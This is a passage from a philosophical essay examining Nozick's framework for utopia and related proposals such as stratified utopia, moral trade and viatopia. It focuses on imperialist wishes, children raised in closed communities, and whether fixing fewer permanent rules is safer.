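| Stratified utopia | Which region serves which wishes | What happens within each region | Whoever has power when the division happens |
| Moral trade | Who owns what at first, and the rules of exchange | Who ends up with what | The owners |

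A later generation could regret the decisions in the second column as much as it would regret a badly designed utopia. MacAskill's list of what viatopia might need even includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. The results of trade depend on when it happens as well as on who owns what. Forethought notes that the same bargaining rule could give different results now than after everyone became very rich, because some people who are easy to satisfy now would want far more once their ordinary needs were met.

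In *Stability and Utopia; A Critique of Nozick's Framework Argument*, Fowler says that the good parts of Nozick's theory are not new and the new parts are not good. His more serious complaint, which Bader quotes, is that communities will see the minimal state as forcing its ideals on them. This is clearest for the people Nozick calls imperialists, who want to make everyone live in their kind of utopia, because the state would stop them.

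Bader replies that imperialists could still run their own community exactly as they liked, but they couldn't conquer their neighbors. No arrangement can guarantee that everyone gets what they want for other people, because such wishes often conflict, but in principle everyone could have the kind of community they want for themselves.

Bader's reply is a good answer to a would-be conqueror, but many decent people also care about how strangers live. Someone who wants nobody anywhere to keep animals in tiny cages has a wish about other people's communities, so the reply sets that wish aside too. The framework therefore favors people who want to be left alone over people who think some things are wrong everywhere.

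### Children who know no alternative

The right to leave is hardest to apply to children. Suppose a religious community teaches its children that nothing outside is worth seeing, and gives them too little education to live anywhere else. None of them leaves at 18, even though they are all free to go.

If the state makes the community teach its children about other ways of life, it overrides the parents' idea of a good community, which may be one where children never doubt how they live. If the state does nothing, the parents can lock in their children's lives, and the right to leave means very little.

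Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* quotes Nozick as saying that children must somehow learn about "the range of alternatives in the world", but Nozick didn't work out how. The post argues against compulsory education laws, partly because a state could use them to teach its own opinions, and favors letting neglected children sue their parents or community leaders when they grow up.

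A lawsuit would help some people who had already left. But the better a community hid the alternatives, the less likely its children would be to realize they had grounds to sue.

Natural Rights Libertarian also expects such cases to be rare, because a community has to sell something to pay for things like medical care. It therefore has to teach its children useful skills, and trading with outsiders will bring news of the wider world. This is plausible for most communities today, but it depends on people having to work. If machines did all the work, a community could live comfortably without selling anything. An AI tutor could teach its children advanced mathematics and never mention evolution, while other AIs screened every message from outside. The children might be richer than any alive today and still not know that they could live differently.

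*Stratified Utopia* proposes "firewalls" that would deliberately keep people near Earth from finding out about the outer regions, since knowing about them might make ordinary life seem trivial. The essay acknowledges that this is unfair to people who would be better off farther out, and suggests moving them there when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection.

What a person would endorse on reflection may depend on when you ask. A newborn has no attachment to any way of life, so an idealized version of the newborn might choose whichever region offers the best life. An adult who has spent forty years near Earth might choose to stay and be horrified at the thought of sending the children away. Somebody has to decide whether to ask the newborn or the adult, and that decision could determine how nearly everyone lives.

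Closed communities would also interfere with Nozick's method for finding good ones. Suppose that in each of two communities, every generation has twice as many children as there were parents. In one, half the children leave when they grow up, while in the other nobody leaves. After ten generations, the open community is the same size as before and the closed one is 1,024 times its original size, even if life there is much worse. Communities would then spread because they kept their children in, and their growth would be weak evidence that people liked them.

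A compromise could require fairly little of parents. For example, the state might require every child to learn a language that outsiders speak and to spend a few months elsewhere before adulthood. This seems justified, even though it would impose one idea of childhood on every community and some would consider it a disaster. Parents would still have many years to show their children what is good about their way of life, whereas a child who never learns of any other could miss a life they would have preferred.

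### Is it safer to fix less?

Defenders of these frameworks can admit that every arrangement fixes something but argue that fixing less is safer. Evan Williams's calculation about 15 practices also applies to permanent rules. If each rule has the same independent 5 percent chance of containing a serious mistake, the chance that all are sound is about 86 percent for three rules and about 8 percent for fifty. People can also correct their mistakes about whatever the framework leaves open. This is a strong reason to prefer a framework to a complete design, and it applies whether the good is simple or complex, since people can be wrong about either.

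The number of rules in a framework can be a misleading guide to how much choice it leaves open, though, because one rule may settle nearly everything else. "Start from the wishes of everyone now alive" is a short instruction for an AI that carries out coherent extrapolated volition. But it counts animals and future people only as far as people now alive would care about them, and that restriction could matter more than fifty laws about housing.

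A framework that fixes less is also no safer if someone else will fix what it leaves open. If a society has no rule against extortion, its most ruthless members may end up deciding what happens to everyone's resources. If it lets parents hide the outside world from their children, the parents may end up deciding how those children live. In both cases, an extra rule may protect more choices than it takes away.

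How much a framework achieves also depends on how demanding the right moral view is. On an easygoing view, a society of varied communities that people can freely leave may already be close to the best feasible future. On a fussy view, keeping near-best futures possible does little good unless people choose one. Forethought thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they chose one without anyone aiming for what is best. Someone with a fussy view might want the framework to encourage people to look for the best future, but others could reasonably object that the framework was no longer neutral.

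One remedy is to let later people change the framework itself. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which no generation gives a final answer about how to live. This would avoid settling on a narrow ideal that only seemed excellent at the time. But if a majority could change everything, it could abolish the right to leave. If the founders made that right much harder to change than the other rules, they would also protect any mistakes in its wording, as a permanent ban on slavery would.
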